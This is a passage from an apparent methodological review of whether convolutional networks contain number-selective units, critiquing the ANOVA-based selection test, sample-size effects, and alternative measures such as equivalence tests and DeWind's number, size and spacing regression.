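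Of the 37,632 units in that layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed the test. About 370 would be expected to pass by chance if no unit responded systematically to anything in the images, so chance of that kind can't account for most of them. But the layer consists of 768 filters, each applied at 49 positions, and units that share a filter are copies of one detector applied to different parts of the image. The 3,601 units could belong to as few as 74 filters, so the layer could respond to number in far fewer than 3,601 different ways.

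The percentage also doesn't show how strongly number affects each unit. Zhang and Wu criticized the 2019 result for using too few images, but a referee raised this problem with their own use of the test. The referee asked for an effect size, such as the share of a unit's variation that number explains, and noted that Zhang and Wu had not corrected for testing so many units at once.

Nasr and colleagues found units with preferred numbers across the whole range from 1 to 30, but their distribution was very uneven. The most common preferred number was 1, with 1,110 units, followed by 2 with 826, 4 with 494 and 6 with 374. Only 19 units preferred 22. The count rose again at the top of the range, to 81 units for 28 and 133 for 30. Nieder and Merten had seen a similar pattern in monkeys, where 1 was also the most common preferred number and the highest numbers were slightly over-represented while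 the monkeys looked at the first display.

Nasr and colleagues averaged the tuning curves of all units with the same preferred number. On a linear number scale, the averaged curves fell more steeply towards smaller numbers than towards larger ones. The researchers then fitted symmetrical bell curves to these averages on linear, square root, cube root and logarithmic scales. The fit was significantly better on each of the three compressed scales than on the linear scale, but the logarithmic fit did not differ significantly from the other two compressed fits. On the linear scale, the curves grew wider as the preferred number rose, with a correlation of 0.96, whereas on the logarithmic scale their width was nearly constant. Neurons show the same pattern, which agrees with Weber's law.

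This resemblance to neurons is weak evidence that the units follow number. In the standard set, total area and total perimeter are both proportional to number. A tuning curve that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of perimeter is therefore also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of number, so a unit tuned to perimeter would look just as much like a number neuron.

Another difficulty is that lining units up by their highest average response would produce a peak even if the responses were random, because every unit has a highest average somewhere. Nieder and Merten guarded against this by finding each neuron's preferred number separately in each half of the data. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.80. Nasr and colleagues describe no such check for the network, where each point on a unit's tuning curve is an average over 21 images.

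### Matching and summation units

Nasr and colleagues next asked whether the selective units carried enough information to compare numbers. They trained a small second network, with 16 units in its middle layer, to report from the selective units' responses whether two images had the same number of dots. When the numbers differed, the second was 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.6 times the first. The small network was right for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Like people and monkeys, it made more errors when the two numbers were closer together and, for a given difference, when they were larger.

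The second network's training and test images all came from the same three sets, so it could have matched images by any feature that rises with number in all three. Nasr and colleagues also did not train a comparison network on units that had failed the test. The 81% therefore shows that number can be read out of the selective units, but not that they are better for this than the rest of the layer.

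On matching trials that the network got wrong, the selective units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of what it was on correct trials. Nasr and colleagues take this as evidence that the tuning matters for performance, and a similar drop occurs in monkeys. But it also means that the units were not fully invariant, since they responded differently to different images with the same number of dots, and by enough to be associated with errors.

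Some theories of number perception build tuned units out of summation units. Nasr and colleagues found that summation units made up only 0.5% of the final layer, 0.9% of the layer before it and 2.3% of the layer before that. Setting them all to zero in these three layers left the share of tuned units and their average tuning curves largely unchanged, but matching accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. Some drop was to be expected because the summation units in the final layer were among the selective units that provided input to the second network. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a network does not need summation units to develop tuning to number.

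That conclusion depends on a narrow definition. To count as a summation unit, a unit had to pass the test for number and prefer either 1 or 30, and a straight line had to explain more than half the variation in its tuning curve. If a unit's response was inversely proportional to number, it would fall steadily from 1 to 30, but a straight line would explain only about 46% of the variation over the 16 numbers, so the unit would count as tuned to 1. In the area-and-density set, average item area is also inversely proportional to number. Only about 190 of the 1,243 units that preferred 1 or 30 met the definition, and an unknown share of the others may also have had responses that only rose or only fell with number.

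Viswanathan and Nieder argued that monkey neurons preferring one item cannot be decreasing summation units, because their responses drop too sharply to carry information about three or more items. But a network unit that subtracts a fixed amount for each item and sets negative totals to zero would drop just as sharply. A peak at either end of the tested range is weak evidence of tuning in any case. Viswanathan and Nieder accept this for the upper end. They think most neurons that preferred five items, the largest number shown, would probably have preferred a larger number.

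### Small numbers and the convex hull

In the shape-and-hull set, the hull had a constant circumference, which Zhang and Wu describe as an equal area. The areas are equal only if the pentagon also keeps its shape, since a flattened pentagon encloses less area than a regular one with the same circumference.

The lack of a hull control for 1, 2 and 4 items matters more, because 2,430 of the 3,601 selective units (67%) preferred one of those numbers. Nieder and Merten did not control the hull either, so the resemblance between the preferred numbers in the network and in monkeys doesn't show which property the units respond to. The same problem with small numbers arises in *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense*, which specifies a regular pentagon as the hull for every number from 1 to 30.

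A unit that prefers a small spread can pass or fail, depending on how quickly its response falls as the spread grows. The next table compares two invented units. The broad unit's activation is 1 minus the share of the field that the hull covers. The narrow unit's activation falls four times as fast and reaches zero when the hull covers a quarter of the field. The values come from the average hull of randomly placed dots in a circular field, ignoring dot size. For the shape-and-hull set, the pentagon is assumed to cover half the field, and groups of up to 4 items are assumed to be placed at random.

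| Unit | Image set | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Standard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Broad | Shape and hull | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Narrow | Standard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | Shape and hull | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broad unit's response keeps falling from 6 to 30 items in the standard set but stays level in the shape-and-hull set. The test should reject the unit for this interaction if its responses are steady enough. The narrow unit does not respond above 4 items in either set, except to an occasional image of 6 dots that happen to be close together. Up to 4 items, the hull varies with number in the same way in both sets. The test would find a clear effect of number, no effect of set and no interaction, and would classify the unit as tuned to 1 or 2.

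The narrow unit is plausible, because replacing negative totals with zero produces this kind of cut-off. A unit that preferred an intermediate spread could peak at 4 for a similar reason, although its responses would be erratic because the hull of 4 randomly placed dots differs so much between images. The 2,430 units may not follow the hull, but the experiment did not rule it out. It did test the 1,171 units that preferred 6 or more items with a controlled hull at their preferred number. Showing pairs of dots both close together and far apart would have been a simple test of the units that preferred 2.

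### What the interaction can catch at one dot

The interaction does offer some protection at small numbers, especially against units that respond to dot size. A single dot covers about 154 pixels in the standard set and 1,200 in the area-and-density set, so a unit that prefers large dots should respond much more to a single dot in the second set, and its curves for the two sets should differ in shape.

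The interaction test can miss a unit whose curves differ between sets at only one number, because it covers all 16 numbers at once and the agreement at the other 15 dilutes the difference. Suppose that a unit's activation varies with a standard deviation of 1 within every group, and that its average is 0 for every group with two or more items. For a single dot, its average is 4 in the area-and-density set, where the dot is large, and 1 in each of the other sets. F is then about 5.3 for number, above the threshold of 2.1, but only about 1.3 for both the interaction and set, below their thresholds of 1.8 and 4.7. The unit passes as selective for the number 1, even though it responds four times as strongly to a large dot as to a small one.

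Comparing the sets directly at one dot would easily detect this difference. With seven images per group and the same 0.01 threshold, that comparison would detect a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, whereas a gap confined to one number in one set must reach about 3.5 standard deviations to produce a significant interaction. The test would be more sensitive to a unit that was silent for all larger numbers, because its responses would vary less overall. Even so, the test is least able to detect the influence of other features in sharply tuned units, which respond to only one or two of the 16 numbers and look most like number detectors.

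### An image with nothing in it

Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, extended the test to images with no items. They used the same network design and 600 images showing 0 to 4 dots, with 40 images for each combination of number and set, compared with seven in 2019. Of the 37,632 final-layer units, 3,939 (10.47%) passed, and 20% of these preferred the empty image. With numbers from 0 to 30, 3,496 units passed, and 23.1% of these preferred zero. A larger share of units, 16.91%, passed in an untrained version of the network.

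The image sets differed slightly from those of 2019. Standard dots had a radius of 18 pixels instead of 7. The area-and-density set kept its earlier total area and average distance between dots, and now also held average luminosity at 20%. The third set used a triangular hull for 3 and 4 dots but left the hull uncontrolled for 0, 1 and 2. The larger standard dots also made the first two sets more alike at small numbers. A single dot covers about 1,018 pixels in the standard set and 1,200 in the area-and-density set, so the test has little chance of detecting a unit that responds to the size of a single dot.

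This kind of control is impossible at zero, because the empty image was the same plain dark background in all three sets. A unit's response to it could differ between sets only by chance. Nasr and Nieder had to add random noise to the activations of the convolutional units because the network would otherwise have responded the same way every time.

The empty image also differs from all the others in almost every respect. It has no total area, perimeter, hull or contrast between items and background. An evenly lit blank image could match the others in average luminosity, but it would still have no edges. A unit that responds to the absence of edges would therefore pass the test and appear to prefer zero.

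Nasr and Nieder argue that these units represent zero as a number, mainly because their responses fall gradually as the number of dots increases. Units that preferred the empty image responded more to one dot than to two, and more to two than to three, as expected if zero comes just before one on a number line. In tests with pairs of images, a classifier that used the selective units also confused zero with one more often than with two, as monkeys and crows do.

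A unit that responds less as total edge length increases would show the same gradual fall. From one dot to four, total edge length rises from about 113 to 452 pixels in the standard set, and from about 123 to 246 in the area-and-density set, where total area is constant. Edge length therefore increases with each step from zero to three dots in both sets. But the gradual fall rules out a unit that registers only whether anything is present, because that unit would respond equally to one dot and to three.

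Nasr and Nieder also tested whether the tuning mattered by silencing units, which means setting their activation to zero. They trained a classifier to name the number of dots from the activity of the selective units, and it was right for 84.6% of new images, compared with 20% for guessing. Silencing the units that preferred zero dots made the classifier much worse at recognising the empty image. Silencing an equal number of other selective units left this ability intact but made the classifier worse at recognising images with dots. The classifier therefore relied on the units that preferred zero to recognise an empty image, but the result would be the same if those units detected a blank screen rather than the number zero.

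## What happens to those units with more and more varied images

With more images, a unit that passed the test Nasr and colleagues applied can fail it, although its responses have not changed. The test counts a unit as invariant if it detects no effect of image set, even if there were too few images to detect one. More images make smaller effects detectable, so more data can make a real number detector harder to identify with this test, when it should make it easier.

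### Larger samples

Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with 5 to 100 images per condition (one number in one image set). The published share of selective units, based on 7 images per condition, was 9.6%. The share fell to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80. They told the conference's referees that the results were similar when they used every whole number from 1 to 30. They concluded that the object-recognition network has no number sense, and that the 2019 result came from a sample far too small for a layer of 37,632 units.

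The test analyses each unit separately, so whether 336 images are enough for a given unit depends on how strongly the image set affects it, not on how many other units the layer has. The number of units affects only how many pass by chance.

Chance does not explain the decline either, because units that responded to neither number nor image set would pass just under 1% of the time, whether there were 7 images per condition or 80. For the share to fall below 1%, almost every unit that responds to any of the images must respond to the differences between image sets strongly enough for the test to detect.

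### How small an effect is enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Suppose that image set accounts for a share *s* of the variation in a unit's responses, leaving aside the variation due to number. With *N* images, power depends on the quantity

λ = *N* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

With three image sets, the average F for the effect of set is about 1 + λ/2. If *s* is 0.5%, λ is 1.7 with 336 images and 19.3 with 3,840, so the average F rises from about 1.8 to about 10.6. The threshold at the 0.01 level stays near 4.6 or 4.7. The test would therefore detect this effect about 7% of the time with 336 images and about 93% of the time with 3,840. The table also shows a slightly larger effect and the results of the experiment.

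| Images per condition | Total images | Power for a 0.5% effect | Power for a 1.6% effect | Units that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 7% | 30% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 960 | 26% | 85% | about 2% |
| 80 | 3,840 | 93% | over 99.9% | none |

If all the units with an effect of number also had an image-set effect of 1.6% and no interaction, the test would miss the set effect in 70% of them with 7 images per condition and in 15% with 20. The share of units passing would then fall from 9.6% with 7 images to about 2% with 20 and practically zero with 80. This matches what Zhang and Wu found. An effect of that size would be enough to produce the whole decline, but 1.6% is not an estimate of the actual effect, because real units differ from one another and many probably have an interaction too.

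The interaction is harder to detect because it can take many more forms. A 0.5% interaction would be significant only about 40% of the time even with 3,840 images.

The collapse is therefore good evidence against exact invariance, the claim that a unit's average response to each number is the same in every image set. Exact invariance was never very likely, because the averages would have to match exactly even though the network's weights can take almost any value and the experimenters generate each set by different rules.

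Extra images can only make a real effect of number easier to detect, so the units that dropped out must have failed the test for image set or the interaction, except for the few that had shown an effect of number by chance. The collapse is therefore not evidence that number has no effect. It also leaves open whether the units are approximately invariant, meaning that their responses differ between sets by no more than a stated tolerance, because a unit fails in the same way whether image set explains 2% of its variation or 40%.

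### Units in an untrained network

Zhang and Wu also ran the 336-image test on a network of the same design with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. In this network 12.8% of units passed, more than in the trained network, and their average tuning curves again resembled those of monkey neurons. This share also fell sharply with more images. Zhang and Wu present the 12.8% as an absurd result that discredits the method.

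It is a strong objection to the idea that learning to recognise objects creates the units, but a weaker one to the tuning itself, because a network with random weights still responds to what is in the picture. Its filters respond to edges and patches of brightness, and later layers combine those responses across the image. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper and its reviews, asked whether the architecture alone might support some estimation of number. In their reply, Zhang and Wu took this as a question about how well a trained network generalises, and did not answer the original point.

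Nasr and Nieder treated the units in their own untrained network as a real finding. They averaged across 100 random initialisations, and about a third of the selective units preferred the empty image. The tuning was much less regular than after training. With each response curve scaled from 0 to 1, the average standard error was 0.35, compared with 0.043 in the trained network.

Nasr and Nieder's study is the closest thing to a reply from Nieder's group, although it does not discuss the sample-size objection. With 40 images per condition, 10.47% of the trained network's units passed, while Zhang and Wu had found only about 2% with half as many images per condition. But Nasr and Nieder showed the network only five numbers, for a total of 600 images. Power to detect an effect of image set depends on that total, and for a 0.5% effect it was only about 14%, between the first two rows of the table.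 The noise they added to the network would have made small differences between sets even harder to detect, and the sets were more alike than in 2019. The result is therefore compatible with the collapse that Zhang and Wu describe.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* still uses the test and reports that 7.7% of units pass in an untrained network and 5.7% in a trained one, although its main argument is about whole layers.

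### Measuring the effect of number

An effect size gives more information than a count of units that pass. The usual measure for an analysis of variance is η² (eta squared):

η² = variation explained by number / total variation

A referee asked for this measure, and Zhang and Wu replied that the average η² of the selective units fell from 0.25 to 0.08 as the number of images per condition rose from 5 to 100. The way the test selects units would produce such a fall, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the effect of number fades as the data improve. With 5 images per condition, a unit reaches significance only if number explains at least about 11% of the variation in that sample, while with 100 images less than 1% is enough. With few images, units whose effects happen to look large are therefore more likely to be selected, which makes the average too high.

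The value of 0.08 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no units are left at that sample size, because there would be nothing to average. Perhaps a few units remained, too few to show on the graph, or perhaps the value comes from a different network. An 8% effect is small, but it is 16 times the 0.5% effect of image set that would usually be enough to exclude a unit when there are 80 images per condition.

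A unit can show a significant effect of number and still be a poor detector. For example, if a unit responds one standard deviation more strongly to 8 dots than to any other number, the number of dots explains about 5.5% of the variation in its responses. With 336 images, its F would average about 2.3, just above the significance threshold of 2.1. If a response above the midpoint between the two average responses counts as a detection of 8 dots, the unit detects 69% of the images with 8 dots but also responds above the midpoint to 31% of the others. With 16 equally common numbers, only about 13% of its detections would be correct.

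*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several measures of selectivity for objects and finds that they, too, give different results. Even the most selective units missed many examples of their supposed category, responded to many images outside it, or both. The paper recommends measures based on hits and false alarms, which would be just as easy to report for units that prefer a number.

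### Testing for invariance directly

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. The researchers first set the largest difference they will tolerate, and a unit passes only if the data rule out anything larger.

For example, suppose a unit's average response ranges from 0 to 5 across numbers, its responses within each condition have a standard deviation of 1, and the researchers will accept a difference of up to 0.5 between image sets. They then measure averages of 2.00, 2.15 and 2.30 for the three sets.

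With 336 images, F for image set is about 2.5, so the unit passes the original test. But a 90% confidence interval for the largest difference, the usual choice for an equivalence test at the 0.05 level, runs from 0.08 to 0.52. This extends past the tolerance of 0.5, so equivalence remains unproven. With 3,840 images and the same averages, F rises to about 29, and the original test rejects the unit even though it is nearly invariant. The interval now runs from 0.23 to 0.37, entirely within the tolerance, so the unit passes the equivalence test.

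These averages combine all the numbers, so differences at individual numbers could cancel out. A stricter version of the test compares the sets at each number separately. With 7 images per condition, no unit could pass it, because the interval would extend 0.88 on either side of the observed difference. Passing would require at least 22 images per condition, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

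Choosing a tolerance takes some judgement. A tenth of the range between a unit's lowest and highest average may be reasonable for a unit that distinguishes 4 dots from 16, but too wide for one that is supposed to distinguish 28 from 30. Researchers should choose the tolerance before they see the results, since almost any unit would pass with a wide enough one.

### Many units and new images

Chance could account for up to about 10% of the selective units in the 2019 study, because the 1% false-positive rate applies to all the units that have no real effect. The referee who asked for an effect size suggested that probably 1% of the selective units were false positives, which understates the problem.

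The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 37,632 units, it would lower the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.0000003. The correction makes sense for the effect of number, which a unit must show. Applying it to the effects of image set and the interaction would be a mistake, because it would make them much harder to detect and let more units pass as invariant.

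Researchers can also select units with one group of images and measure them with another. The new images give an unbiased estimate of how much number affects each unit, and show whether its preferred number stays the same. Generating more images to test a network takes almost no effort. The strictest test also uses a new kind of image, because a unit selected with three image sets may not be selective for number in a fourth.

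Nasr and Nieder trained a classifier to judge from the selective units' responses whether two images had the same number of dots, then tested it on new pairs. It was right for 80% of all pairs, including 79.3% of those from the area-and-density set and 80.3% of those from the shape-and-hull set. The classifier evidently did not depend on the standard images, where total area rises with number. But the new images followed the same rules as the old ones, so the result does not show that the classifier would work with other sizes or arrangements of dots.

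The referee who raised the problem of false positives also objected to relying on counts of selective units. The referee argued that number sense is an ability of the whole system and need not depend on tuned units, so it would be better to read number out of the whole layer. Zhang and Wu conceded that the ability might be distributed across many units, and their next experiment supports the referee's view.

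### A network trained to name numbers

Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of items, and it was 95.6% accurate on new images of the same kinds. Of the units in its final convolutional layer, 68.4% passed the test for number selectivity, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per condition. With that many images, the test would detect a 0.5% effect of image set about 98% of the time.

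Most units in a layer can therefore pass the test even with thousands of images, so the object-recognition network did not fail merely because the test becomes impossible. However, the training rewarded this kind of invariance, since the network had to give the same answer for the same number in all three image sets.

The invariance did not extend far beyond those sets. When Zhang and Wu made the dots vary 50% more in size, accuracy fell to 64.2%, and the share of selective units declined steadily as they added images, reaching zero at 100 images per condition. That accuracy is still about ten times the chance level for 16 numbers. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a layer can carry a good deal of information about number even when none of its units pass the test for selectivity.

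The network remained accurate for 1, 2 and 4 dots, giving the exact answer more than 85% of the time, but its errors spread over a wider range from 6 dots upwards. Zhang and Wu compared this to subitizing, people's ability to recognise up to about four items quickly and exactly. The area chair who accepted their paper was not persuaded, and asked them to say only that the network handled the change better for small numbers than for large ones.

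The spacing of the possible answers may explain part of this advantage. Each step from 1 to 2 to 4 doubles the number, whereas 28 and 30 differ by only 7%. A network that estimated number from area or edge length would also make fewer errors on the small numbers, because a moderate change in dot size would rarely change its estimate by a factor of two.

### Changes of shape and colour

An earlier experiment varied more than dot size. In *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, Xiaolin Wu, Xi Zhang and Xiao Shu trained a smaller network to recognise 1 to 6 white circles on a black background. The circles varied in size, and their total area was statistically independent of their number. The network was almost perfect on new images of this kind. The next table shows its average accuracy across the six numbers on other kinds of images. Guessing would give 17%.

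| Test images | Average accuracy | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, 50% more variation in size | 86% | Too few, mainly for 5 and 6 |
| White squares | 76% | Too many |
| White triangles | 45% | Too many |
| Colours swapped | 42% | Too many for 1 and 2, too few for 5 and 6 |
| White rings | 22% | Too many |

With the wider range of sizes, the network was again more accurate for small numbers, scoring at least 96% up to four but only 55% for six. Small numbers lost this advantage when the shape changed. The network classified a single triangle as one item only 33% of the time and usually classified it as two. It was 93% accurate for six triangles and 99% accurate for six rings, but only because it overestimated almost everything else and six was the highest answer available.

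The errors with different shapes are roughly what one would expect if the network relied partly on edge length. A triangle's outline is 29% longer than that of a circle with the same area, and a square's is 13% longer. A ring has an inner edge as well as an outer one. Although total area was independent of number in the training images, total perimeter still tended to rise with number. But edge length cannot explain the failure with swapped colours, because swapping black and white does not move any edges.

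The three researchers then trained a network on outlines only, adjusting the sizes so that total edge length had nearly the same distribution for every number of objects. This network was about 94% accurate on similar images. When they enlarged the objects by 50%, accuracy fell to 46% and the network classified 97% of the five-object images as having four. When they shrank the objects by 50%, accuracy fell to 36% and it classified 90% of the three-object images as having four.

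They infer that the network had learned to use the edge length of each object. This makes sense because, if total edge length stays the same, more objects must have shorter outlines, so outline length becomes a clue to number. They conclude that no choice of training images can prevent a network from learning some statistical shortcut.

That conclusion is too strong. If sizes vary widely enough, both edge lengths can correlate only weakly with number, as total area and item area can, so neither would be much use as a shortcut. The experiment shows that this network failed with sizes outside its training range, but not what would happen with a much wider training range.

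A convolutional network can compute number while ignoring size and shape, so the problem isn't a lack of capability either. Wu, Zhang and Shu designed one that does this with just 54 weights, all set by hand. It repeatedly strips away each object's boundary pixels without breaking the object apart, until each object is a single pixel, and then counts the pixels. This works for any object without holes. When they tried to learn the weights by ordinary training, the errors did not stabilize, even when training started close to the correct solution.

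### Everyday objects

When Nasr and colleagues and Zhang and Wu tested object-trained networks for number, the networks had learned from photographs, but the test images showed only simple shapes. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) considered whether this mismatch had hidden an ability to represent number in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*. They also suspected that the number units in earlier studies might be a "mere statistical coincidence". Chance cannot explain most of the original 9.6%, but it is reasonable to doubt the claim of invariance.

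Brandes and colleagues generated pictures of 10 kinds of everyday object, such as bottles and doughnuts, with the same 16 numbers of objects as in 2019. In the main set, objects were smaller when there were more of them, so that they covered the same total area. A second set removed this link between size and number, and a third showed 10 kinds of object that the networks had not seen in training. They trained some networks to name the objects, some to name the number and some to do both, then applied the usual test with 16,000 images.

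In the final layer, 147 units (0.39%) passed in the network trained on objects, 19 (0.05%) in the one trained on number and 71 (0.19%) in the one trained on both. All three shares are below the chance rate of 1%, so here too most units must have responded to differences between the image sets. The test was very strict, because with 16,000 images it had about an 87% chance of detecting an effect of image set that explained just 0.1% of a unit's variation. The few units that passed also don't look like detectors for a range of numbers. In the network trained on number, they all preferred 28 or 30, mostly 30.

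The networks trained on number could still recognise it. Brandes and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines how many examples of each number a network finds with how often its answers are right. A perfect score is 1. The networks trained only on number scored 0.64 on the main set, and those trained on both tasks scored 0.69. On the other two sets, the average for both types was about 0.54. They call this effective generalisation. That seems generous given the drop, but guessing among 16 numbers would score only about 0.06.

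These results confirm the referee's point with more varied images, because a network can name numbers fairly well when almost none of its units pass the test. The results are less clear about training on objects alone. Number was difficult to read out from any layer of the object-trained network, and Brandes and colleagues conclude that such training is not sufficient. They also mention that researchers could read out number from another object-trained network, and suggest that the task there was easier because it used six widely spaced numbers instead of 16 closely spaced ones.

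In *CNN models' sensitivity to numerosity concepts*, Upadhyay and Varma (2023) found signs of sensitivity to number in networks trained to recognize objects, without selecting any units. They showed the network VGG19 pictures of one to nine items and compared the activity of its entire final fully connected layer for each pair of pictures. Activity was generally more similar when the numbers were closer together, or when the ratio between them was closer to one.

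They repeated this with six kinds of image. One held total area equal, another held total outline length equal, and others mixed shapes and areas. The last kind came from the internet, where the relation between similarity and number was weakest. Each kind of image left other features free to change with number. When total area was equal, for example, items became smaller as their number rose, so two pictures with similar numbers also had items of similar size. The layer's activity could have followed item size in that experiment and some other feature in the next. Using the same weighted sum of activations to read out number from all six kinds of image would have been a better test of whether the layer represents number separately from those features.

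## Measuring how much number, size and spacing drive a response

Regression can show how strongly number drives a unit compared with area or spacing, which a pass-or-fail test cannot. It fits a weighted sum of features to the unit's responses and estimates a weight for each feature. However, the features of a dot picture cannot all go into one regression, because total area is exactly number times item area. A researcher could shift weight from number to total area and item area without changing any prediction, so no amount of data could determine the right weights.

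DeWind and colleagues avoided this problem by describing each picture with only three quantities, which an experimenter can vary independently. One is number, and they named the other two size and spacing. *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense* (DeWind, 2014) gives the derivation and describes an experiment on 20 adults.

### Three axes

The definitions are:

size = total area × item area

spacing = field area × sparsity

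With the number of dots fixed, size increases when the dots grow, and spacing increases when they move apart. Logarithms turn the products into sums. Since log total area equals log number plus log item area, log size equals 2 × log total area minus log number. Rearranging gives:

log total area = ½ log number + ½ log size

log item area = −½ log number + ½ log size

The same steps give field area and sparsity in terms of number and spacing. For equal round dots, log total perimeter is a constant plus half of log number and half of log total area. Substituting the formula for total area gives ¾ log number + ¼ log size, plus the constant. The table lists these weights for each feature.

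| Feature | Number | Size | Spacing | Angle from number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total area | ½ | ½ | 0 | 45° |
| Item area | −½ | ½ | 0 | 135° |
| Field area | ½ | 0 | ½ | 45° |
| Density | ½ | 0 | −½ | 45° |
| Sparsity | −½ | 0 | ½ | 135° |
| Total perimeter | ¾ | ¼ | 0 | 18° |
| Perimeter of one item | −¼ | ¼ | 0 | 135° |
| Coverage (total area ÷ field area) | 0 | ½ | −½ | 90° |

The three weights in each row give the feature's direction in a space whose axes are log number, log size and log spacing. The cosine of the angle between two directions **u** and **v** is their dot product divided by their lengths:

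cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

If number, size and spacing vary independently over equal ranges, the cosine of the angle between two features is also their correlation on logarithmic scales. Total perimeter is 18.4° from number, a correlation of 0.95. Every other feature in the table is at least 45° from number, a correlation of 0.71 or less.

Logarithms have a second advantage. Equal distances along any axis correspond to equal ratios, which matches Weber's law.

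### A unit that looks number-driven

For a single unit, the regression is:

activation = *c* + β₁ log₂ number + β₂ log₂ size + β₃ log₂ spacing

Each β is the change in activation when its quantity doubles and the other two stay the same. Together, the three weights form a direction that researchers can compare with the directions of the features.

Suppose the weights are 0.8 for number, 0.25 for size and 0 for spacing. The unit's direction is then about 1° from total perimeter and about 17° from number, even though the unit looks number-driven because number has more than three times the weight of size. The next table shows how much the unit's activation changes when the number of dots doubles, depending on which feature stays the same.

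| Feature kept the same | Size becomes | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | same | 0.80 |
| Item area | 2 times | 1.05 |
| Total area | one half | 0.55 |
| Total perimeter | one eighth | 0.05 |

A unit that responded only to number, with a weight of 0.8, would change by 0.80 in every row. This unit hardly responds to number when total perimeter is held constant.

If spacing has no weight, a unit is closer to total perimeter than to number once its size weight exceeds about one-sixth of its number weight, so the size weight has to be estimated precisely. Suppose a unit has a number weight of 0.8, the images cover a fourfold range of number, size and spacing, and the unit's responses vary around the fitted values with a standard deviation of 1. If the unit followed total perimeter, its size weight would be 0.27. With 125 images, the 95% confidence interval for the size weight extends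 0.28 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would not rule out total perimeter. With 2,000 images, the interval extends only 0.07 on either side.

The angles also depend on how the axes are scaled. If size were defined as the square root of total area × item area, its regression weight would double, and the same unit would be 32° from number and 2° from total perimeter. The unit would still be much closer to total perimeter than to number, but a claim that a unit lies "within 20° of number" means little without the definitions of the axes.

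### Weights for people's choices

DeWind used the same three quantities to analyse choices between two arrays. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the ratios of number, size and spacing between the right array and the left, the probability of choosing the right one is:

P(right) = ½ + (1 − γ) × [Φ(β₀ + β₁ log₂ *r*₁ + β₂ log₂ *r*₂ + β₃ log₂ *r*₃) − ½]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, β₀ is any preference for one side, and γ is the share of trials on which the person guesses. A larger β₁ means the person discriminates number more finely. β₂ and β₃ measure biases from size and spacing.

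The dissertation illustrates this with an invented observer whose weights are 2.36 for number and 0.5 each for size and spacing. If this observer never guesses and compares 8 dots with 16 of the same size and spacing, about 99% of choices are correct. If the 8 dots have twice the size and spacing of the 16, accuracy falls to about 91%, as if the larger array held only 12 dots. For 16 dots against 18, with size and spacing again favouring the smaller number, accuracy is only about 27%. Below-chance performance on incongruent pairs may therefore simply reflect a small difference in number and large differences in other features, even if the observer uses number.

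The invented observer lies 17° from number and 13° from total perimeter, so total perimeter is the nearest feature. This doesn't mean the observer uses total perimeter, because spacing clearly affects its choices and total perimeter doesn't depend on spacing. The nearest feature is only the best match among the features compared, and a response can be some distance from all of them.

DeWind showed 20 adults two arrays of 8 to 32 dots for a quarter of a second and asked which had more dots. Five people completed 7,500 trials each and the others 750. Number influenced every participant's choices, but none met the criterion for judging by number alone. For 17 of them, number explained the choices significantly better than any other listed feature. Total perimeter explained them better for two, and for one the data did not show whether number or total perimeter was better. Nineteen of the 20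 tended to judge arrays with wider spacing as more numerous.

Separating the weights can also make experiments with different images easier to compare. Earlier researchers found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on two commonly used sets of dot images and questioned whether such tests measure a stable ability. DeWind and Brannon (2016), in *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments*, applied the model to the same data and obtained measures that depended less on the choice of images.

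The method also works for neurons. DeWind recorded from the ventral intraparietal area of monkeys that had not learned to discriminate number, the same area in which Viswanathan and Nieder had reported number neurons. Some neurons encoded number, but others encoded various other features in equal proportion, and few responded most to an intermediate value. A program that classified the images did better with neurons outside the number-only group than with those inside it. Regression thus gave a different picture from a count of neurons that pass a test. Many neurons each carried a little information about number, mixed with information about other features.

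### What the weights can miss

The regression fits straight lines, so it can miss a tuned unit. If a unit responds most to 16 dots and less, by equal amounts, to 8 and 32, the rise and fall in its average response cancel out and its number weight is zero. Most of the units that Nasr and colleagues reported had roughly this kind of tuning curve, although many peaked at 1, the low end of the range.

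A better model for such a unit is a bell curve along some direction in the space:

activation = *f*(*a* log₂ number + *b* log₂ size + *c* log₂ spacing)

The researcher estimates the direction and the shape of the curve together. The direction determines how the unit's preferred number shifts when size or spacing changes. A unit tuned to number keeps the same preferred number. If a unit is tuned to total area, doubling size halves its preferred number, and if it is tuned to density, doubling spacing doubles its preferred number. Tuning to total perimeter is much harder to detect this way, because size has to increase eightfold to halve the preferred number. Over the fourfold range of size in these experiments, such a unit would shift its preferred number only from 16 dots to about 10.

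Another option is to treat each level of number as a separate category, as an analysis of variance does. This captures a response curve of any shape, but it still misses interactions unless the model includes them. A unit might respond strongly to a few large dots and to many small ones without showing much effect of number or size alone.

The method also cannot assign a weight to a feature outside the space. The three axes determine total perimeter only if all the dots are round and the same size, and they do not describe contrast, colour, shape or clustering. DeWind suggests adding terms for features such as brightness and contrast, which an experimenter can vary independently of the three axes.

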